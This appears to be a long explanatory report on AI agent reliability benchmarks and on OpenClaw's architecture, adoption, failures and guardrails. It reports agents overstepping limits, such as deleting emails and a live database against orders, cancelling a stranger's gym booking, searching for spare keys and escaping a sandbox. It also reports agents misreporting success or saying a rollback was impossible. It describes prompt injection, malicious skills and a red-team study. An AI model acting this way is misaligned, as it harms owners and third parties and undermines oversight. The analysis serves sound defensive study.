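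Across the 15 agents in Princeton's table, more accurate agents are usually more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92, but reliability varies less than accuracy. The least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds 80% of the time and has an overall reliability of 0.85.

It is hard to say how much less reliability has improved than accuracy, because agents' scores fall only in the upper part of the reliability scale. None has a robustness score below 0.84, and an agent that reported 50% confidence after every task would get a Brier score of 0.75 whatever its results. Accuracy also affects the predictability score. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so its predictability score rises just because it succeeds more often. For these reasons, the scores for separate dimensions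 are more informative than the overall trend.

**Predictability.** Calibration clearly improved, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Some of this may simply reflect higher success rates, since an overconfident agent becomes less overconfident if it succeeds more often while reporting the same confidence. Higher success rates can't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. On tau-bench, however, overconfidence remained severe, and only the newer Claude models improved, by a modest amount.

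Discrimination is the cleaner test because an agent can't improve it merely by succeeding more often. It generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Scores in the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest. A company that used that agent's confidence to decide which jobs to send to a person would do almost as well by choosing jobs at random.

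**Safety.** Agents also clearly improved at following rules, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was an incorrect charge or refund. It is less clear that the remaining violations became milder. The six agents with the highest overall reliability have severity scores from 0.45 to 0.88, and each score depends on few cases because these agents broke few rules.

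Outcome consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to choose similar actions across runs but take them in a different order, and the cost of the same GAIA task varied a good deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem.

The formula may explain part of this. An agent with 16.7% accuracy can't score below 0.44 on outcome consistency, because most of its runs must fail and so agree with each other, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy can score 0. The least accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. Much of that score comes from tasks it failed every time.

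**Robustness.** Most agents coped almost perfectly with faults and changed formats, but the faults may have been too mild to reveal much. In the paper's pseudocode, a faulty call gets up to three automatic retries, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the tests ran that way, about one fault in ten persisted, and the agent saw an error on about 2% of its calls rather than 20%. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may search for something else. Customers often word the same request differently, so for many businesses this is the more relevant test.

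### How far the results can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of the work people give to agents. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and acknowledge that another might have produced a different reliability profile. This is a serious limitation, because a company that buys a model can't retrain it but can change its harness. The PREreview reviewer made a similar point about retries and human checkpoints, which are among the main ways to make an agent more reliable.

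The language model used to judge safety may itself be unreliable. Turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use, where the best accuracy can require some randomness.

Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that showed the slowest progress. In *New Paper*, they also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. A straight line through their early results would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Two years of data can't settle whether that forecast is right.

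### Success at least once and success every time

The Princeton tests covered models only up to May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In November the OpenClaw Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenClaw, published ShellBench, a test that included both. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reported results for 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 graded runs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the test to 19 models and 84,600 runs.

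ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant, planning a journey or checking freight charges. Its developers based them on patterns in more than 10 million requests that users had made to personal assistants and agreed to share. The agent gets a short request and a workspace that typically holds nearly 200 files, some outdated or conflicting. It tries each task three times in each harness at each of three reasoning-effort settings.

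Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k. Pass^k matters more when nobody will check the agent's work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, traces pass@k to research on writing code and pass^k to tau-bench.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on ShellBench, completing 62.5% of single attempts. The table compares its results over three attempts with the results expected if each attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success.

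| Result over three attempts | GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least once | 75.1% | 95% |
| Succeeds every time | 48.8% | 24% |
| Succeeds once or twice | 26.3% | 70% |
| Never succeeds | 24.9% | 5% |

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.375³, and the chance of three successes would be 0.625³. The real agent's results were much less random. It failed all three attempts on about a quarter of tasks, and these account for about two thirds of its failed attempts. Many failures were therefore tied to particular tasks, and trying again wouldn't have helped much.

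An employer who can identify the hard tasks could remove much of the unreliability by not giving them to the agent, but a good deal would remain. If GPT-6 Astra did only the tasks it had completed at least once, its success rate per attempt would rise from 62.5% to about 83%. Even then, it would complete only 65% of those tasks on all three attempts.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in one test, 75% and 49%, describe the same three attempts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) incorrectly reports that the score dropped from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated.

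Other tests with repeated runs show how much the choice of measure can matter. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.31%, but second by the share of tasks completed every time, at 46.89%. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 36, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 every time and Claude solved 9. A programmer might therefore choose Claude if good tests can catch its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra otherwise.

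A benchmark that records only one run of each task can't measure how consistently an agent succeeds. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, and nearly a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores came from which run the benchmark happened to save. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) presents a method for separating this variation between runs from real differences between tasks.

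### How strictly ShellBench grades

The best agent's 62.5% success rate on ordinary errands depends on how ShellBench defines failure. Ninety of its tasks have a list of requirements, usually seven or eight, and an attempt fails if it misses even one. The failures, more than a third of the total, may therefore include attempts that met most of the requirements.

One task asks the agent to pick a restaurant for four people after work. One guest is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame, the organiser has to be back online by 8:45, and the group doesn't want to spend more than usual. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but a recent email says it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has a table, but at the wrong branch. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the decision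 on budget and timing.

Without that requirement, the pass rate for this task would have been 87% instead of 26%. The requirement follows from the request, which asked for "the exact files you used". In an expense claim, a missing source might mean that somebody has to redo the search, but for a dinner among friends it would hardly matter. Similar requirements to name sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so ShellBench's pass rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent's work is good enough to use, and better evidence of how often an agent does everything it should.

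The grading also has errors. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the 90 tasks with lists of requirements, and it was also one of the models under test, where it came third. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they upheld 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. A single wrong fail is enough to fail an attempt, so some acceptable work probably failed. The judge graded each attempt once, so some of the apparent inconsistency between attempts may come from the judge.

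The publisher also makes OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses it tested. Koc is the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, and several of the paper's other authors maintain the software. The results show no obvious favouritism, as OpenClaw came third, averaging 43.0% against 44.7% for the leader, Pi. The choice of tasks could still favour OpenClaw, because it was built for the kind of work they involve, requests to personal assistants. The Foundation is releasing 20 of the tasks, so outsiders can check at least those.

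### What the two studies show together

Both studies found that good agents often fail at a task they have already completed. GPT-6 Astra's Princeton consistency score, calculated roughly from ShellBench's results, is 0.77. The older agents in Princeton's table score between 0.55 and 0.87, so there is no sign of a large improvement. The comparison is inexact because the tasks differ and because a score from three runs overstates an erratic agent's consistency even more than a score from five.

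The ShellBench and Princeton results agree less on whether stronger models are more consistent. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results over three attempts in 26% of cases, compared with an average of 33% for all the models. Princeton found that smaller models are often just as consistent, and one model is weak evidence against that pattern. The ShellBench result also doesn't settle whether such gains will eventually make separate work on reliability unnecessary.

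ShellBench also compares harnesses, which the Princeton study did not. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts 54.7% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 37.7% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's. Koc and colleagues caution that each harness combines different instructions, tools and software, so the results can't show which of these caused the difference. Among the five best models, changing the harness typically moved the single-attempt pass rate by 9.6 points, and changing the model typically moved it by 7.9.

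In a ShellBench task about freight charges, 340 of 846 attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of charges from the wrong month. Across all the tasks, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety requirement, and so did 11.2% of the attempts that got everything else right. These failures vary greatly in severity, but ShellBench counts them all the same, whether an agent forgets a detail or leaks a password. In another task, 646 attempts failed because the plan didn't properly cover a child's pickup from school, and an agent could fail that requirement just by not mentioning the pickup.

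Neither study systematically tests resistance to attack, although some ShellBench workspaces contain phishing emails. Both also use short, separate tasks in which every attempt starts afresh. The Princeton group stopped its agents after 10 minutes on GAIA and 5 on tau-bench, whereas discussions of time horizons involve day-long tasks. An agent that manages someone's inbox for a week has to remember on Friday what its owner forbade on Monday. Neither study measures whether an agent would do so, or whether a user who saw it doing something wrong could stop it in time.

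## How OpenClaw works, spread and failed

Both of those failures happened to one OpenClaw user in February 2026. Her agent lost track of what she had forbidden and kept going when she told it to stop. OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and command through chat apps. Many users connected it to real email and files for weeks at a time, so its failures include some that short tests miss.

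### From a chat message to an action

OpenClaw is built around a program called the gateway, which runs on the user's computer or a rented server. The gateway connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and Discord, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analysed the security of the February code. The user picks a language model, such as Claude or Kimi, which usually runs elsewhere and exchanges text with the gateway over the internet.

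Suppose someone sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to move a dentist's appointment. The gateway combines the message with the recent conversation and text files from the agent's workspace, which hold the agent's name and personality, its operating instructions, notes on its tools and facts about its owner. It sends all of this to the model. The gateway is also the agent's harness, so it carries out the model's requests, such as opening the dentist's website. It then sends the model's answer to WhatsApp.

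When Willison (2026) asked an OpenClaw installation to list its tools, the list included editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser and running shell commands. The shell is a text interface for operating a computer directly, so an agent that can use it can do almost anything its owner's account allows. It can also install programs to give itself abilities that weren't on the list.

OpenClaw keeps notes between conversations. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term memory file and daily logs, which the agent can edit along with its own operating instructions. A correction from its owner, or a bad instruction from somebody else, can therefore still apply days later if the agent writes it down.

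The agent can also act when nobody has sent a message. Every 30 minutes by default, the gateway prompts the model to work through a checklist, a routine called a heartbeat. Users can also schedule jobs, such as a briefing at seven each morning.

Users teach the agent new kinds of tasks by installing skills, which are add-ons that consist mainly of written instructions and sometimes include code. Strangers publish thousands of them on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection. The security company Snyk (2026) reports that a skill gets every permission the agent has, including access to files, passwords and messages.

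Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, noted that OpenClaw is most useful when it can reach its owner's whole digital life. It can't find a free slot without seeing the calendar, or tell the dentist without sending a message. But the same permissions let it wipe the calendar or write to everyone in the address book. A researcher named Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such systems "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous.

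Attackers can also use the agent's access. In a prompt injection, someone hides text in an email, web page or file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. Krebs on Security cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule, under which a system is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. An assistant that answers its owner's email meets all three conditions by design.

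By default, OpenClaw can reach every file and service on the personal computer it runs on. Owners can limit this access by running it on a separate machine and connecting only the accounts they choose, perhaps letting it read a calendar but not change it. This takes some skill to set up, and every restriction reduces what the agent can do.

### How it spread

Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project and put the first version on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on November 24, 2025. The tool relayed WhatsApp messages and was first called Warelay. Willison traced the later names through the project's records. It was Clawdis in December and, from early January, Clawdbot, the name under which it became famous. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw three days later.

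The surge came in late January, when a post about the project appeared on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that the project gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, up to January 29. A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user adds with one click. A fork is a copy of the code that a user makes, often to change it.

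| Date in 2026 | Stars | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 85,000 | 11,500 forks |
| End of January | 114,000 | |
| February 15 | 196,000 | 600 contributors of code |
| March 2 | 247,000 | 47,700 forks |

In March, The Wire China reported long queues at pop-up events where Chinese technology firms installed OpenClaw for the public, including retirees and housewives. These events brought in people who might not have been able to install it themselves. One of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

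Within a few weeks, dozens of Chinese companies had also released their own tools, many built on OpenClaw's code. Programmers elsewhere wrote smaller alternatives such as NanoClaw and PicoClaw, and "claw" became a general word for an agent that runs on its owner's machine and takes orders by chat.

OpenClaw and the products derived from it differ in how well they resist attacks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested OpenClaw and five derivatives with simulated attacks. Attempts to steal passwords and other credentials never succeeded against OpenClaw, but succeeded 86% of the time against Tencent's QClaw and 57% of the time against AutoClaw, another derivative. The percentages are consistent with only 14 attempts on each product, so small differences mean little, but a gap between none and 12 out of 14 is unlikely to be due to chance.

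Steinberger announced in mid-February that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over OpenClaw. The foundation is now an American nonprofit with full-time staff, though Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions. When OpenClaw announced the foundation, it promised to be neutral toward all models and laboratories. It also named OpenAI as a major donor and described a team inside OpenAI, led by Steinberger, that works on the product. OpenAI is therefore pursuing AGI while helping to build a tool for everyday errands, which makes it harder to divide developers into those who want AGI and those who want practical tools.

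Version 2.0 followed on August 30, with easier installation, a new browser app and sessions that several people can share. OpenClaw counted 933 contributors to the release. The project had put out 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, before pausing for nearly seven weeks ahead of version 2.0. That pace is fast for volunteers, but it makes an agent's behaviour harder for users to predict, since an agent tested on Monday could be running on different software by Thursday. Version 2.0 still left the sandbox off by default.

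### Stars are not users

Most of the well-known numbers about OpenClaw measure interest rather than use. A person can star a project without installing it, or install it and abandon it after an evening. An article from UN University nevertheless placed the software on "millions of ordinary machines". The excitement may also have lifted shares in Raspberry Pi, a British maker of tiny computers that can run OpenClaw. They rose by as much as 42% in a single day in February, though traders weren't sure why and the company's chief executive had just bought stock.

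Some figures that look more like measures of use don't show how many people use OpenClaw. The foundation's announcement mentioned 4.5 million "new claws being born every week", which would make more than 200 million in a year, but it didn't define a claw. It could be an installation, an agent or a single session, and one person can create many. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, but one owner could register several.

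Even an installation doesn't prove that anybody wanted OpenClaw. Krebs on Security describes an early 2026 attack on Cline, a coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

China's daily token consumption, a measure of AI use, rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March. These figures cover all AI models, so the increase can't be attributed to OpenClaw.

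Nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents did real work in a given week or what share of their jobs went well, partly because the software runs on its users' own machines. The failures that people reported therefore can't be turned into a failure rate. The success stories are no more representative. Snyk collected testimonials from developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, but people whose agents did little had less reason to write one.

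A single failure can still show that the software permitted a harmful action, because a working limit would have blocked it. Deciding whether that limit is worth its drawbacks would require the failure rate, which is missing.

### A lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had let OpenClaw sort a small test inbox for weeks. In late February she connected it to her real inbox, asked it what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway.

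Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation and its tool results grow too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

OpenClaw partly guards against this by prompting the agent to save important information to its memory files before compaction, but the model has to identify what is important. A rule is safer in the workspace's operating instructions, which the gateway sends to the model on every turn. It should then survive compaction, though the model might still break it.

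Yue could not have learned of this danger from weeks of good results on the test inbox if that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident, but a more cautious person could easily have made it. Repeating a test can reveal random errors, but not an error that occurs only under a condition the test never creates.

The agent's failure to stop is harder to explain. In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, tells it not to do that at 6:01, tells it to stop at 6:02 and writes "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it keeps issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Compaction of her original instruction doesn't explain this, because her orders to stop were new. They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished what it was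 doing, or the model may have received them and carried on.

The harness lacked two limits that don't depend on the model's memory. It could have blocked every deletion until Yue approved it, and it could have included a stop command that ended the program without passing through the conversation.

Yue also blamed compaction, but she wasn't sure that was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She added that she may have missed one, but hadn't figured that part out.

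Accounts of the damage conflict. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 deleted emails, Goldman wrote that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The screenshot suggests the agent deleted less than the entire inbox, since one command targeted messages from before February 15 that weren't on a list to keep. It also refers to putting them in the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover some.

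The story spread because of Yue's job. Few people would have heard of it if it had happened to a retired teacher, so the publicity isn't evidence of how common such accidents are.

### A misread instruction

The Wire China described a Shanghai consultant, surnamed Luo, who tried QClaw, Tencent's tool for controlling OpenClaw through WeChat. Luo asked it to organise his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients.

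The model seems to have misunderstood the request, perhaps by treating some of the files as clutter, but Luo's account doesn't establish that. It may have interpreted the request correctly and botched the move, for example by deleting the originals after a copy had failed. To improve the model, a developer would need to know which error occurred. Sending deleted files to a recycle bin, or copying the folder before changing it, would have protected Luo's reports in either case.

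Asking Luo for approval might not have saved his files. He would presumably have approved a plan to sort them into two folders, since he wanted that, and the agent may have made its mistake only when carrying out the plan.

Undo doesn't help once a message has been sent. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to iMessage to automate some tasks. OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages to people in his contacts. A cap on messages per hour or a list of permitted recipients would have limited the damage, even if the model had got the task completely wrong.

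In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 understood what its owner wanted but harmed someone else in pursuing it. The owner, an Australian man, had asked it to get him into a gym session. The agent found that the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, then reported that this had worked and that its owner had moved from fourth to third. A backup of the man's own files would not have protected the stranger who lost a place. The agent needed a limit on what it could do to other people's bookings, and the gym's website should have enforced that limit too.

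Some apparent failures may be the owner's doing. In February an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent's account published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison thought an agent could have done this by itself, but that a person could just as easily have told it to. Without a record of the owner's instructions, an outsider can't tell whether an agent acted on its own or did as it was told.

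### Malicious skills

A malicious skill exploits the agent's tendency to follow instructions in order to harm the agent's owner. The skill may be advertised as a share-price tracker, but its setup instructions tell the agent to download a "required" program from a stranger's website. The program is in a password-protected archive so that virus scanners can't inspect it, and the skill supplies the password. The skill may also tell the agent to ignore security warnings. If the agent complies, the program can copy passwords or leave a way for the attacker to get back in.

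Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in February and found at least one critical security issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%. That figure spread widely, often as a measure of malware, but Snyk confirmed malicious content in only 76 skills, or 1.9%.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as critical. The most common critical finding on ClawHub was a suspicious download, a category that includes files from unknown websites and unfamiliar GitHub users. An honest hobbyist's skill could easily be flagged for this. Such a download warrants a closer look, but it doesn't prove an attack.

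*ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious. *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a much larger study of agent skills that confirmed 157 as malicious.

| Audit | Skills examined | Confirmed or likely malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Study cited by Vaughan | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

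The first two agree closely. The third is lower by a factor of twelve, perhaps because it covered different collections or required stronger proof.

These percentages don't measure a given user's chance of having installed a bad skill. Snyk claimed that anyone who had installed a skill in the past month faced a 13% chance of a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people chose skills at random. The 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, a different marketplace, had no critical findings. One ClawHub account was responsible for more than 40 malicious skills built on the same pattern, which raises the count but doesn't show that anybody installed them. Popularity doesn't prove that a skill is safe, since attackers can inflate download figures.

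Snyk also sells security software and used the announcement to promote it, so its presentation deserves more caution than its data. In the headline, Snyk announced prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. According to the text below it, 1,467 skills had a security flaw of any severity, and 2.6% of ClawHub's skills contained prompt injection. In the post, Snyk also reported exposed passwords or keys in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, but the technical report, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives 0.7%.

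Snyk's claim that its critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of malicious skills is partly circular. Its researchers built the set of confirmed cases by checking skills that the scanners had already flagged, so the set could not include a malicious skill that every scanner missed.

Still, 76 confirmed cases are enough to show that the marketplace lacked basic limits. Anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill without a security review. Once installed, a skill for checking the weather could read the user's passwords. A review before publication would have caught some of the attacks, and separate permissions for each skill would have reduced the damage from the rest.

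Reviewing a skill once isn't enough if it changes after installation. Moltbook's own skill had agents download its instructions again at regular intervals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could therefore have changed the behaviour of every agent that used the skill, at any time and without review.

### Exposed and hijacked agents

Users manage OpenClaw through a web page, which some left open to the internet by mistake. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of exposed installations in a quick search. An intruder could read months of private messages and take the passwords and keys the agent used. The intruder could also write to the user's contacts in the user's name and alter the replies the user saw.

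This can happen without any mistake by the model. What was missing was an ordinary safeguard, a login that is on by default. According to a figure cited in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), 63% of internet-connected OpenClaw installations had no authentication. The figure excludes installations that stay off the public internet, so it isn't the share of all users who were exposed.

Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, which anybody could submit. An attacker hid an instruction in a report's title, and the agent's model mistakenly followed it. By also exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got OpenClaw into an official Cline update. The agent could have read and sorted strangers' reports without being able to install software.

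### Runaway bills

Users pay the model's provider for the tokens an agent uses. The Wire China reported that some people ran up large bills by leaving agents running in the background. *DIY AI bot farm OpenClaw is a security 'dumpster fire'*, Briefly's repost of an early article from The Register, called some of the bills "shocking".

Heartbeats can cause this without any malfunction. One every 30 minutes makes 48 a day. If each sends the model 100,000 tokens of instructions and past conversation, at $5 per million tokens, the cost is 50 cents a heartbeat, $24 a day and $720 a month, even if nothing ever needs doing. Shorter conversations or discounts for repeated text would greatly reduce the cost, but a new user may not know that the agent is spending money at all.

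A daily spending cap would prevent the worst of this. It is unusually easy to build because the harness only has to add up costs, whereas a limit on harmful emails has to distinguish them from useful ones. But the agent may stop halfway through an important job.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

In February, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, and the agents communicated by email and on Discord. The agents could run any shell command and rewrite their own instructions, and some had administrator rights.

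Something went wrong in ten of the study's eleven main cases. In the other, two agents worked together to solve a download problem. In the first case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash, which she didn't own, a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After she confirmed twice, it wiped its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to set up the mail software again by hand.

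A false report of success can do more harm than the failure, because the owner has no reason to check. It would also mislead a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary.

Several agents complied far too readily with requests from people other than their owners. One refused to reveal a social security number from an email, then supplied the full email, including the number and bank details. The agent Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the contents of nine. When an attacker adopted the owner's display name in an existing channel, Ash detected the different account number and refused. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier refusal. This time Ash accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its memory files and gave the attacker administrative control.

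In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it passed the link to another agent without being asked.

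Five further cases describe attacks that failed. An agent refused to spread instructions that a researcher had hidden in code, in an image and in fake system commands. A request to forge the sender of an email also failed, however the researcher reworded it. Two agents rejected a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Their reasoning was poor, though, because they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken.

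The agents also showed much less initiative than their reputation suggests. They often got stuck during setup, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. Scheduled jobs often failed to run because of bugs in OpenClaw. Most of the damage came from agents doing what someone asked, even though that person had no right to ask it or the agent didn't understand the consequences.

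Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found the method that worked, and the study doesn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Its agents also had fewer restrictions than a careful company would allow. Many of the worst cases involved Ash, which ran on Kimi, but the researchers didn't try the same attacks on every agent, so this doesn't show that Claude was safer.

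The study separates faults that better engineering could fix from ones that may be inherent in the technology. Storing the owner's permanent Discord number in the agent's instructions would make it harder to impersonate the owner there. Prompt injection is harder to fix, because instructions and ordinary content both reach the model as tokens in the same text, and nothing reliably marks which is which. Shapira and colleagues therefore doubt that extra software around the model can solve every problem they found. But a harness can limit the damage from a planted instruction even without recognising it, by requiring the owner's approval, through a channel the agent doesn't control, before the agent deletes a file on anyone's instruction.

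## How guardrails work and what they cost

A harness can enforce an approval step by blocking an action until someone approves it, whatever the model requests. An instruction to ask first is only text in the model's input. It makes an unapproved action less likely, perhaps much less likely, but if the model requests the action anyway, the harness carries it out.

### A code freeze made of words

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should be changed without permission, but the agent erased the app's live database anyway. SaaStr reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and counts eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised changes.

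Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, gave panic at empty query results as the reason for the deletion. A language model's later account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it requested the deletion. The deletion was possible because the app used a single database both for trying out changes and for storing real records, which SaaStr hadn't realised. An agent that could edit the test data could therefore erase the live data too.

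With separate test and live databases, the agent would have erased only test data. A read-only login to the live records would also have prevented the deletion, because the database would have rejected the command. If the harness had held back every deletion until Lemkin approved it, he would have had a chance to refuse. None of these safeguards was in place, but Replit kept earlier versions of the database, and Lemkin used them to recover his data.

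A Replit user nearly didn't try to roll back his deleted database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate test and live databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. According to Replit's current *Production databases*, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes in the test database's structure to the live one. It first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

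Some risk remains. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the data in that column is lost. The published app can also write to the live database, so a bug in code the agent wrote could still delete records. The protection also means that users have to correct live records by hand and that the agent's copy may be slightly out of date, but these are small inconveniences compared with the accident it rules out, the one that happened to Lemkin.

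### Least privilege

After the incident, Lemkin advised people to be completely sure which data an agent can touch, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one team whose agent has the same permissions as the employee using it. Another team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for an engineer, who makes the repair.

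The rule doesn't help when the task itself requires a dangerous permission. A refund agent has to be able to send money, and no permission setting can block wrong refunds while allowing right ones. A lower maximum refund would limit the loss, but the agent would then have to pass larger refunds to a person.

Spare access keys can also defeat least privilege. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. Such a key might belong to a different task and open far more than the agent needed. Least privilege therefore requires removing access that nobody meant to grant, which is tedious. Someone also has to predict what each task will need, because an agent with too little access stops halfway.

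### Sandboxes

An agent in a sandbox can install programs and delete files, and the owner can throw the whole workspace away. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore freely, and that team used a sandbox and ran automatic tests before any of the work went live.

To do useful work, an agent eventually needs access outside its sandbox. A sandboxed agent can draft an email to a client, but someone has to give it outside access before it can send one, and the same access would let it send a harmful email. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, since each new ability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox may also fail to contain an agent. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its controlled environment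 in July and hacked Hugging Face.

### Approval and approval fatigue

An approval step lets a person decide cases that a permission setting is too crude to handle. It works only if the person reads the request, and people who receive too many start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

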